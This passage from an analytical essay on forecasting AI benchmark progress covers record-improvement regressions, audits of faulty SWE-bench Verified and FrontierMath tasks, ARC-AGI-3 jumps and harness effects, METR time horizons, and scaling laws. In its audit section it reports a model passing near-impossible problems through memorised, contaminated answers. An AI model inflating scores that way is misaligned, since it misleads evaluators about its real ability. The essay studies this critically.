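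Pooling hundreds of benchmarks reduces the noise, but it only gives a slope for the average benchmark. The regression would also count a slowdown caused by a floor as part of the ordinary shrinkage. The lack of a slowdown in the 2021 data is therefore good evidence that the typical benchmark had not yet reached its limit, but it gives little information about where that limit was.

### Two audits of faulty tasks

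In 2026, audits of two prominent benchmarks gave a better idea of how large irreducible error can be.

The first benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 software problems from open-source Python projects. A system must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after software engineers reviewed a larger set and removed problems they considered faulty.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). For example, some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it left out.

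Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no system could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, which OpenAI considered a slowdown. On the full benchmark, that gain is 0.35 in log-odds. If the 82 problems were impossible, the score on the other 418 rose from about 90% to 97%, a gain of 1.25. The 82 problems may therefore explain most of the apparent slowdown.

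Knowing that a ceiling exists would not have been enough to forecast its level. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems were faulty, which would put the ceiling at 90–95%.

The ceiling is also less firm than this arithmetic suggests, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. OpenAI attributes this to contamination, meaning that the model's training data included information about the problems. On one problem, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description didn't explicitly mention. A system can therefore pass the apparent ceiling by using memorized answers, and a record score achieved that way would be poor evidence of better programming.

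The second benchmark, FrontierMath, consists of difficult mathematics problems written by experts. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The full update in June addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected or removed 19 of 50.

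If all 19 had been impossible to answer correctly, no system could have scored above 62% on the original Tier 4. The true ceiling was probably higher. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected tier, about ten points higher than before. If that is right, its original score was about 78%, so it must have received credit for some of the faulty problems.

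According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Comparisons between models therefore largely hold, but the higher scores can distort forecasts of records. A rise from 78% to 88% is 0.73 in log-odds, over three times the median first improvement in the benchmark fit, and here a change to the test would have caused it. A forecaster should rescore the old systems on the new version or start a new series.

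Neither benchmark existed when Erdil and Sevilla collected their data, so the audits don't contradict their conclusion about 2021. The audits do support the warning, because even after expert review, a benchmark can have an irreducible error of around 15%, and the people who run it may not discover this until the best systems are close to the limit.

### How often large jumps should occur

Erdil and Sevilla also used the scatter around the fitted line to estimate how often sudden large improvements should happen. They rounded its standard deviation to 1 on the double-logarithmic scale. A 95% range covers about two standard deviations in each direction, so the largest improvement in the range is e⁴, or about 54, times the smallest. For example, if the median improvement is 0.1 in log-odds, the range runs from about 0.014 to 0.74.

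They illustrate this with a benchmark whose first improvement is 1 unit of log-odds. With a slope of −0.5, the median improvement falls to about 0.135 after 55 improvements. Another improvement of 1 unit would then be about 7.4 (e²) times the median. That is two standard deviations above the middle of the distribution, and the chance of an improvement at least that large is about 2%. With the fitted slope of −0.573, the median would reach 0.135 after about 33 improvements.

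From this, Erdil and Sevilla conclude that at most one improvement in fifty should be about ten times as large as recent ones. This is consistent with the benchmark fit, where a standard deviation of 1.08 implies that about one improvement in 61 should exceed ten times the median. They also checked the actual errors and found that roughly 2% were off by a factor of 7.4. This supports the model for jumps of about that size but is weak evidence about jumps of 50 or 100 times the median, which should be far too rare to check in this dataset.

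The frequency is per improvement, not per year. Such a jump would be unusual on any one benchmark, but the dataset's 1,552 improvements should include about 25 of them. A tenfold jump is also not always dramatic, because the median improvement at the tenth record is only 0.057 in log-odds. An improvement ten times as large would lower an error rate of 20% to about 12%.

The model leaves out trend breaks, so the estimate also treats jumps as independent. It therefore probably understates how often rapid progress lasts for several records.

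### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Scores on a later benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, rose very quickly, which shows how this assumption can fail. Chollet (2026) introduced the benchmark as a set of turn-based games without instructions. A system must explore each game, work out the goal and plan a solution. People could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The April revision of the paper gave the best score as 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

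The next two models did not beat this. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. On 1 June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced that Opus 4.8 had set a record of 1.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the next record, 30.16% on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

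The table compares these records with the benchmark model's forecasts. The comparison is an original calculation from the published scores and coefficients, not a result from Erdil and Sevilla or ARC Prize. The first forecast uses the average coefficients. Each later forecast also adjusts α based on the earlier improvements on ARC-AGI-3, using the weights from the random effects model. The ranges include uncertainty about α as well as random variation.

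| Record holder | Score | Log-odds of score | Step | Median forecast of step | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.29 | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.18 | 1.11 | 0.21 | 0.02–2.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.47 | 1.71 | 0.18 | 0.02–1.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.84 | 1.63 | 0.19 | 0.02–1.83 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.52 | 1.36 | 0.21 | 0.02–1.95 |

All four steps are within their ranges, but each is between five and nine times the median forecast. If the forecasts had kept the average α throughout, the last three steps would have been above their ranges.

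Under the model, one large jump could be chance, but four in a row are much less plausible. The chance that four improvements would be this large on average is about 1 in 2,500. Four median improvements with the average coefficients would have raised the score from 0.5% to only 0.9%. The model's coefficients come from results published by 2021, and the pace of progress may have changed since then.

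The series may also be missing a record, for instance between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make the step of 1.71 too large.

### Changes in how ARC Prize ran the test

The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which also lets the model keep its hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. Using this score instead would raise the last step from 1.36 to 7.75, about four times the top of the forecast range.

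The two results measure different things, so they don't belong in one series. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's earlier coverage compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the different harnesses. It also reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none.

OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by switching on retained reasoning and compression, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Tripling a score of a few per cent adds at least 1.1 to its log-odds, about as much as the first step in the table, and this gain required no new model. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet says that general settings available to every user are legitimate but harnesses built for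 the benchmark are not. A forecaster has to choose such a rule before counting records.

Even results from a single harness may not be fully comparable. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high reasoning effort, while Astra's 62.7% came from its maximum setting. Astra scored 54.8% at high effort, and using that score would reduce the last step to 1.03.

### Scores near zero

Log-odds also exaggerate small differences between scores close to zero. In the table, the rise from 0.5% to 1.5% is nearly as large in log-odds as the rise from 30.16% to 62.7%. The March version of Chollet's paper gave the best score as 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the April revision gave it as 0.50%. That difference is 0.30 in log-odds, more than the forecasting model's median forecast for a whole improvement.

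The log-odds scale is easiest to justify when a score is the share of tasks a system solves. ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a score of 0.5% does not mean the odds of solving a game are 1 to 199. Near zero, a little progress on a few games can increase the log-odds substantially. Benchmarks designed to defeat current systems may therefore need a different scale, or at least separate coefficients.

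The log-odds scale can't represent a perfect score, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100.00% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. The list doesn't name the harness, so this score can't simply extend the series in the table.

### Why one famous benchmark is not a test

Choosing examples after seeing their results makes large jumps look more common than they are. ARC-AGI-3 is a tempting example because its scores rose so fast. A benchmark whose record barely moved in 2026 would have attracted much less attention.

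The odds of 1 in 2,500 are less damaging to the model because such a run could have occurred in any of a large number of benchmarks. If each of the 3,765 benchmarks in Ott and colleagues' collection had four improvements and the model were exactly right, one or two should have a run this extreme by chance. The example shows the kind of progress the model would miss, but not how often it occurs.

A fair test would start with a complete list of benchmarks from some period, chosen without regard to their later scores. The forecaster would decide in advance on the harness, the scale and the rule for counting records.

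## Fitting curves to capability over calendar time

A model based on record number can forecast the size of the next improvement but not its date. Other forecasters fit a curve to scores by calendar date, which they can extend to forecast the score on a future date. A year without progress also informs the fit by flattening the curve.

The weakness of this approach is that it uses the date as a proxy for everything that drives progress. The date was a poor proxy for speedruns, where Sevilla's extrapolations by date failed in 2021. It may be a better one for AI, because developers keep increasing training compute and improving their methods. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting language model scores and suggest that a model's release date reflects both trends, especially for leading models.

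The power law also takes a different form. Epoch AI writes it as:

y = a + b · (t + t₀)^p

Here y is capability, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the fit determines a, b, t₀ and p. The pace of progress is b · p · (t + t₀)^(p−1). If p is 1, the pace is constant. If p is 2, the pace doubles each time t + t₀ doubles. For any p above 1, the pace keeps rising, but by a smaller proportion each year.

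The benchmark fit on data up to 2021 implies the opposite, that progress slows down, if records arrive at regular intervals. Improvements that shrink with a slope of −0.573 add up to a total that grows roughly in proportion to time^0.43. Both results can be right if records now arrive faster, or if individual benchmarks slow down while a measure that combines many of them does not.

### Epoch AI's four measures

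Epoch AI's April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, needed measures that cover several years of language models, which few single benchmarks do. It used four:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI added a result for GPT-3.5 to extend it back to March 2022.
- METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI used its natural logarithm.
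- A mathematics index combines several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME school competition.
- An index based on WeirdML V2 measures how well models write working code in five attempts without external tools.

Epoch AI built the last two with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. For the mathematics index, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is:

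P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j · (θ_i − b_j)))

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j determines how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The log-odds of a correct answer are a_j · (θ_i − b_j), so ability is on a log-odds scale that all the questions share. If a_j is 1, a model whose ability is 2 units above a question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering it correctly.

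Epoch AI first corrected each WeirdML score for guessing and for tasks where a perfect score is impossible. For example, if guessing earns 25% and the highest possible score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50% because it is halfway between them.

### Eight curves

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ordered here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
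|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + b·t | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one break | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t·(b + c·ln t), c ≥ 0 | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + b·t + c·t², c ≥ 0 | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b·(t + t₀)^p, p > 1, t₀ > 0 | Rises at a rate set by p |
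| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct), c > 0 | Rises by the same proportion each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t), t₀ > 0 | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

The meaning of each curve depends on the scale of y. Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially. An exponential curve means the logarithm grows exponentially, so the horizon grows far faster than exponentially.

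The last four curves are hard to tell apart over short periods. For example, if an index is 100, 110 and 125 in three successive years (t = 0, 1 and 2), all four can pass exactly through those points. The table extends the curves, with t₀ close to zero in the power law, which makes p about 1.32.

| t | Power law | Quadratic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 133.6 | 134.4 | 135.1 | 135.7 |
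| 3 | 143 | 145 | 148 | 150 |
| 4 | 163 | 170 | 181 | 200 |
| 5 | 184 | 200 | 232 | 350 |

After six months the forecasts differ by only about 2 points, which one unusually good model could easily hide. After three years the hyperbolic forecast is nearly twice the power-law forecast, and after four years it is infinite.

### The expanding-window test

Epoch AI compared the curves with an expanding-window test. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's errors on later data, then added one observation to the fit and repeated this. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for METR's horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI chose these dates so that each curve had at least four or five points to fit, which is few for the power law because it has four parameters.

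At each step, Epoch AI calculated the L2 error for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen the six-month error as the main measure in advance, to balance a useful forecasting distance against the short history of the data.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line did best on WeirdML.

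Epoch AI's text doesn't give the power law's rank on any measure, and the accuracy of individual curves appears only in an interactive chart. Epoch AI reports that several other accelerating curves also did well on each of the three measures, so the data can't determine a precise growth rate. The example above would suggest the same for a six-month test.

The result is good evidence that progress sped up, but it gives little support to the power law. Two straight lines describe a single change of pace around 2024, whereas a power law with p above 1 describes a pace that keeps rising. A forecaster who follows the reasoning line would predict steady progress from now on.

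The winning curve, which fits reasoning models separately, also benefits from hindsight. No reasoning models existed in early 2024, so nobody forecasting then would have known to draw a separate line for them. The earliest fits for the ECI and METR's horizon therefore included none, and Epoch AI doesn't explain how the split curve produced forecasts at that stage.

### Robustness checks

Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways. The first version kept only models that set a new record, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, either by holding the best score flat until the next record or by drawing a straight line between records. The straight lines prevent several small releases close together from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

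To check the rankings, Epoch AI removed one observation at a time, or one continuous tenth of the daily data, and compared the curves again. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this method as approximate and not a formal statistical test.

The difference between WeirdML and the other three measures has at least two possible explanations. Developers have focused much of their recent training on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, but not on WeirdML's restricted format. The simpler explanation is that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

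### Six methods tested on 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast scores on particular benchmarks. Their simplest methods predict the score directly from the release date or from training compute:

score = σ(a·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the date or the logarithm of compute. The log-odds of the score are linear in x, so the score follows an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%.

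The other four methods first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-curve. One measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models.

The extra step doesn't change the shape of the forecast, because putting a straight line into an S-curve gives another S-curve of the same form. It does let the forecast use more data, because every model can help determine the link between general capability and the benchmark score, while only leading models determine the straight line.

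Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They also used an expanding-window test, dividing the models into four groups by release date and predicting each group from the earlier ones. The table gives the L2 error for leading models. An error of 0.1 means 10 percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
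| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Among the forecasts that used an intermediate step, those based on release date gave the best results. However, the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 may be due to chance, because there were few leading models to predict and some test periods lasted only two months. The comparison also lacks a no-change forecast, which could be hard to beat over two months.

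When Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for every model instead of only the leading ones, the release date alone was the worst of four predictors, with an error of 0.146 compared with 0.102 for compute. This is probably because developers release small, weak models alongside their best ones. The date is useful for forecasting the best available score but is a poor predictor of a particular model's score.

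### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on release date and Elo rating, because almost every leading model has a public rating. Their low-elicitation forecast assumes one simple set of software tools for every model, while their high-elicitation forecast also includes the best published results, which often rely on software built for the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple tools and 62.2% with the best public ones.

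| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.73 | None |

RE-Bench scores aren't percentages. A score of 1 matches a human expert, and Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 1.67.

The 87% forecast was about 6 points too high. OpenAI gave the best score as 80.9% in its February 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified. The error was smaller than the method's typical error in the earlier test, and a forecast of no change from 62.2% would have been about 19 points too low. In log-odds, the score rose about two-thirds as much as forecast.

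The shortfall is surprising, because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. They had fitted almost everything to models that predate the shift to reasoning. Faulty tasks are one likely reason for the low score, since their S-curve had a ceiling of 100%. OpenAI's review covers only SWE-bench Verified, so it can't be used to check the 66% forecast for Cybench.

Pimpale and colleagues also estimated when models would reach fixed levels of performance. They expected models with high elicitation to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, where they had scores for only eight models, the interval for matching a human expert ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

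### How METR measures task horizons

The liveliest argument about curves over calendar time concerns METR's horizons. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks and then runs each AI model on the same tasks. For each model, it fits the probability of success p to the human time T in minutes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ T

The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes, the task length at which the right side equals zero. For example, if α is 3 and β is 0.5, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the model has a 73% chance of completing a 16-minute task.

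In its original 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

### The S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disputed that conclusion. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025:

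horizon = γ · σ(δ₁ · date + δ₂)

Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling γ, and slows after that. Ge and colleagues estimated that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. This gap exaggerates the evidence for a slowdown. Both errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves, and the S-curve has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two. METR also fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which weights equal percentage errors equally, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to the latest models. Missing a 4-minute horizon by half adds 4 to the sum of squared errors, but missing a 150-minute horizon by a tenth adds 225. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that fitting different quantities makes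 the comparison unfair.

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their curve, but its shape gives a rough upper limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after the estimated inflection point in June, so a rising curve that passed near 214 minutes at its release would have been lower at the inflection point. The ceiling is twice the height at that point, so it would be below 428 minutes, or about 7 hours. This is only approximate, because Ge and colleagues used an earlier version of METR's data with 170 tasks instead of 228.

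METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than twice the estimated ceiling. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, but this comparison doesn't depend on the exact figure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes fixing a mistake that had inflated recent horizons. The fix lowered them by up to 20%, which is too little to change the result.

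Exponential growth at METR's original pace was also too slow. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from 214 minutes in August 2025, it would have reached only about 8 hours by April 2026. Informal forecasts were too low as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who now works at METR, reviews predictions for 2026 made on 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. A month later, the software engineering predictions already seemed much too conservative.

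### What Ge and colleagues set out to show

Ge and colleagues write that their goal was to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They also call continued exponential growth plausible. They were right about the fragility, since two curves with opposite implications could both fit the data available in early 2026. But in their conclusion they go further and argue that growth is "plateauing or possibly linear". The conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, drops the question mark from the title but keeps the modest statement of purpose.

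They also proposed a second model, in which a model's horizon depends on two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base capability and reasoning each follow an S-curve. Multiplying the two curves can keep overall growth close to exponential for a while, because one accelerates as the other levels off. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. Without another breakthrough, growth would then level off.

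This model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential curve until about July 2026, so earlier measurements can't show whether progress will plateau. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. The chart therefore doesn't cover the predicted plateau.

### How long should a trend last?

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that exponential growth eventually ends but argues that forecasters tend to expect the end too soon. For example, official forecasts of solar power repeatedly predicted that growth was about to level off. The paper also cites the airspeed record, which did level off, at about 3,500 km/h.

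The essay recommends Lindy's law for a trend that nobody understands. Under this rule of thumb, a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If a trend has lasted N years, the chance that it lasts more than k further years is N / (N + k), the same formula as for the wait between records under random search. The essay dates the AI trend to 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives a 22% chance that it will end within two years.

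The answer depends heavily on the trend's starting date. Epoch AI found that the pace changed around the time reasoning models arrived. If the present trend began with o1-preview, it was only 20 months old in May 2026, and the same formula gives a 55% chance of another change within two years. That change could be in either direction, so the formula doesn't favor an S-curve over further acceleration.

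### Power-law and hyperbolic fits to METR's horizons

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares linear, quadratic, power-law and S-shaped curves for ability over time. Ability is on a scale similar to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially. Unlike METR's standard model, the analysis allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

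All four curves fit about equally well. The power law's exponent was above 1, which means the horizon grows faster than exponentially. The table gives the average forecast date for two horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets. The S-curve almost never reached either horizon.

| Curve | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
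| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |

The power law's forecast date for one-month tasks is eight months earlier than the straight line's, and its date for 125-year tasks is about two years earlier. In both cases, the intervals around the two dates overlap. The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals show, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

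The analysis also included a Bayesian fit of a hyperbolic curve, on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The fit starts with a range of plausible dates and narrows it as the data rule some out. The range hardly changed, so the data contained almost no information about when ability would become infinite, or whether it would.

These fits used METR's newer data, which begin around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A METR researcher said that including earlier models, back to GPT-2, would rule out some of the curves, and guessed that a straight line and a power law with an exponent slightly above 1 would fit the whole period best. With the older models added, the four curves still fitted about equally well, although they all fitted poorly around a bend in the trend.

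### Problems with the horizon scale

A fitted exponent is only as reliable as the scale used to measure capability. Nguyen and Fithian found that task length predicts difficulty for AI models well overall, but that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

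One study replaced METR's straight-line relationship between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve. On groups of tasks left out of the fit, the curve had lower errors than the standard method on all 12 of the study's measures. Estimated horizons changed most for models in the 2 to 15 minute range.

If ability rises steadily, the corrected horizon rises quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and then grows more slowly, so a curve fitted to it over calendar time could show a slowdown even though the models' ability hasn't slowed. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and they found that METR's published horizons, after rescaling, nearly match their own estimates of ability. A power law fitted to the published horizons may therefore describe ability better than task length.

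At the upper end, there are too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that leading models passed through in 2025. With 14 tasks, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. A statistician who works with METR also estimated that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them, and the rest relied on estimates. METR says that few of its tasks are still too hard for the latest models.

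### The latest score as a forecast

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, kept the models fixed and varied the date of the test material, for example by testing the same model on news questions from 2018, 2019 and 2020. Their results therefore concern how well an existing model will handle newer questions, not how good the next model will be.

Scores can rise or fall as the questions get more recent. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on questions about later news articles but worse at predicting citations in later scientific papers. In both cases, its score on the latest year's questions predicted its score on the following year's better than any other single year's score did.

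Thomas and colleagues then tested 19 open models on 12 datasets. They compared two ways to forecast a score, using the average of all past scores or using the latest score alone, which assumes no change. Using the latest score reduced the L1 error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it reduced the error by 45.1%.

Suppose a model scores 70%, 66%, 62% and 58% on questions from four successive years, then 55% on questions from the fifth. As a forecast of the fifth score, the average of the first four (64%) is off by 9 points, while the fourth score is off by only 3.

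Every method that modelled the trend or smoothed the data predicted monthly scores better than using the latest score as the forecast. One of these methods was exponential smoothing, a kind of moving average that Erdil and Sevilla also tested on speedruns. A single month may contain few questions, so averaging several months probably removes some of the noise.

Epoch AI didn't include a no-change forecast among its eight curves, so its comparison doesn't show how much any of them adds.

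## Power laws in training compute and the step to benchmark scores

A scaling law uses one of the inputs that drive progress, usually training compute, instead of the date, and relates it to a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. To forecast a benchmark score on a given date, a forecaster also has to estimate how much compute developers will use by then and convert the predicted loss into a score, which is the harder step.

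### A power law with a floor

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.3. The usual scaling law is:

L = E + A · C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is training compute, and the fit determines E, A and α. E is a floor on the loss. It exists because most sentences could continue in more than one way, so no model can predict text perfectly. Only the loss above this floor follows a power law.

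*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) traces this power-law form to 1994, when Cortes and colleagues used it to relate test error to the amount of training data. Kaplan and colleagues applied it to training compute in 2020.

Suppose a model trained with 10²¹ arithmetic operations has a loss of 3.00, and one trained with 10²² has a loss of 2.80. The forecast for 10²³ depends on the floor:

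- Without a floor (E = 0), the whole loss shrinks by the same factor again, 2.80 / 3.00 = 0.933. The forecast is 2.80 × 0.933 = 2.613.
- With a floor of 2, the part above the floor has fallen from 1.00 to 0.80, so it falls by another fifth, to 0.64. The forecast is 2.640.

The two forecasts differ by only 0.027. After five more tenfold increases in compute, they are 1.85 and 2.21, and the first is below the floor assumed in the second. Two models aren't enough to determine which floor is right, because both curves pass exactly through both points.

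### Why loss doesn't determine the score

A benchmark score depends on whether a model's answers are right, while loss averages over every word of a text. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, relate the two in the simplest case. If L is a model's loss on the correct answer to a question, the model gives that answer with probability e^(−L). The expected score is the average of e^(−L) over all the questions, which differs from e^(−average L).

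Suppose a benchmark has two questions. A model with a loss of 1.55 on each has a 21% chance of answering each correctly, so its expected score is 21%. A second model has losses of 0.10 and 3.00. Its average loss is also 1.55, but it has a 90% chance on the first question and a 5% chance on the second, so its expected score is 48%.

The loss in a scaling law is usually measured on ordinary text, not on the benchmark's answers, so it is only an indirect guide to the benchmark score. On one benchmark, Xu and colleagues found that smaller models could outscore larger ones with the same training loss. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models with the same loss also scored differently depending on how the learning rate was lowered during training.

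### How errors grow in the second step

The two-step route first predicts the loss of a larger model from a scaling law, then converts it into a score with a second curve fitted to smaller models. The second curve is usually an S-curve, such as the one that Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, use as a baseline:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(−k · (L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the distance from b to the ceiling, and L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two. The constant k sets the steepness and is negative because scores rise as loss falls.

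Suppose guessing scores 25%, the ceiling is 95%, L₀ is 2.63 and k is −15. The table shows the score at four losses and how much each score would change if the loss were 0.027 lower, which is the gap between the two forecasts above.

| Loss | Score | Change if the loss is 0.027 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 25.3% | +0.1 points |
| 2.80 | 30.1% | +2.3 points |
| 2.64 | 57.4% | +7.1 points |
| 2.40 | 92.8% | +0.7 points |

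An error that barely changes the score near either end of the curve changes it by 7 points in the middle. The curve's maximum slope is a·|k|/4 per unit of loss, which in this example is 2.6 percentage points for every 0.01 of loss.

The second curve has errors of its own. The two small models score 25.3% and 30.1%, barely above guessing, so they give little information about where the steep part lies. If the midpoint were 2.58 instead of 2.63, the curve would predict 27.5% for the larger one. On a test with 400 questions, that is slightly more than one standard error from 30.1%. But the forecast for a loss of 2.64 would drop from 57% to 45%.

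### Broken neural scaling laws

Caballero and colleagues proposed a more flexible curve, which can relate scale directly to loss, error or a benchmark score. They call it a broken neural scaling law. It joins several power laws, each with its own slope, and a "break" is the transition from one to the next. With one break, the formula is:

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

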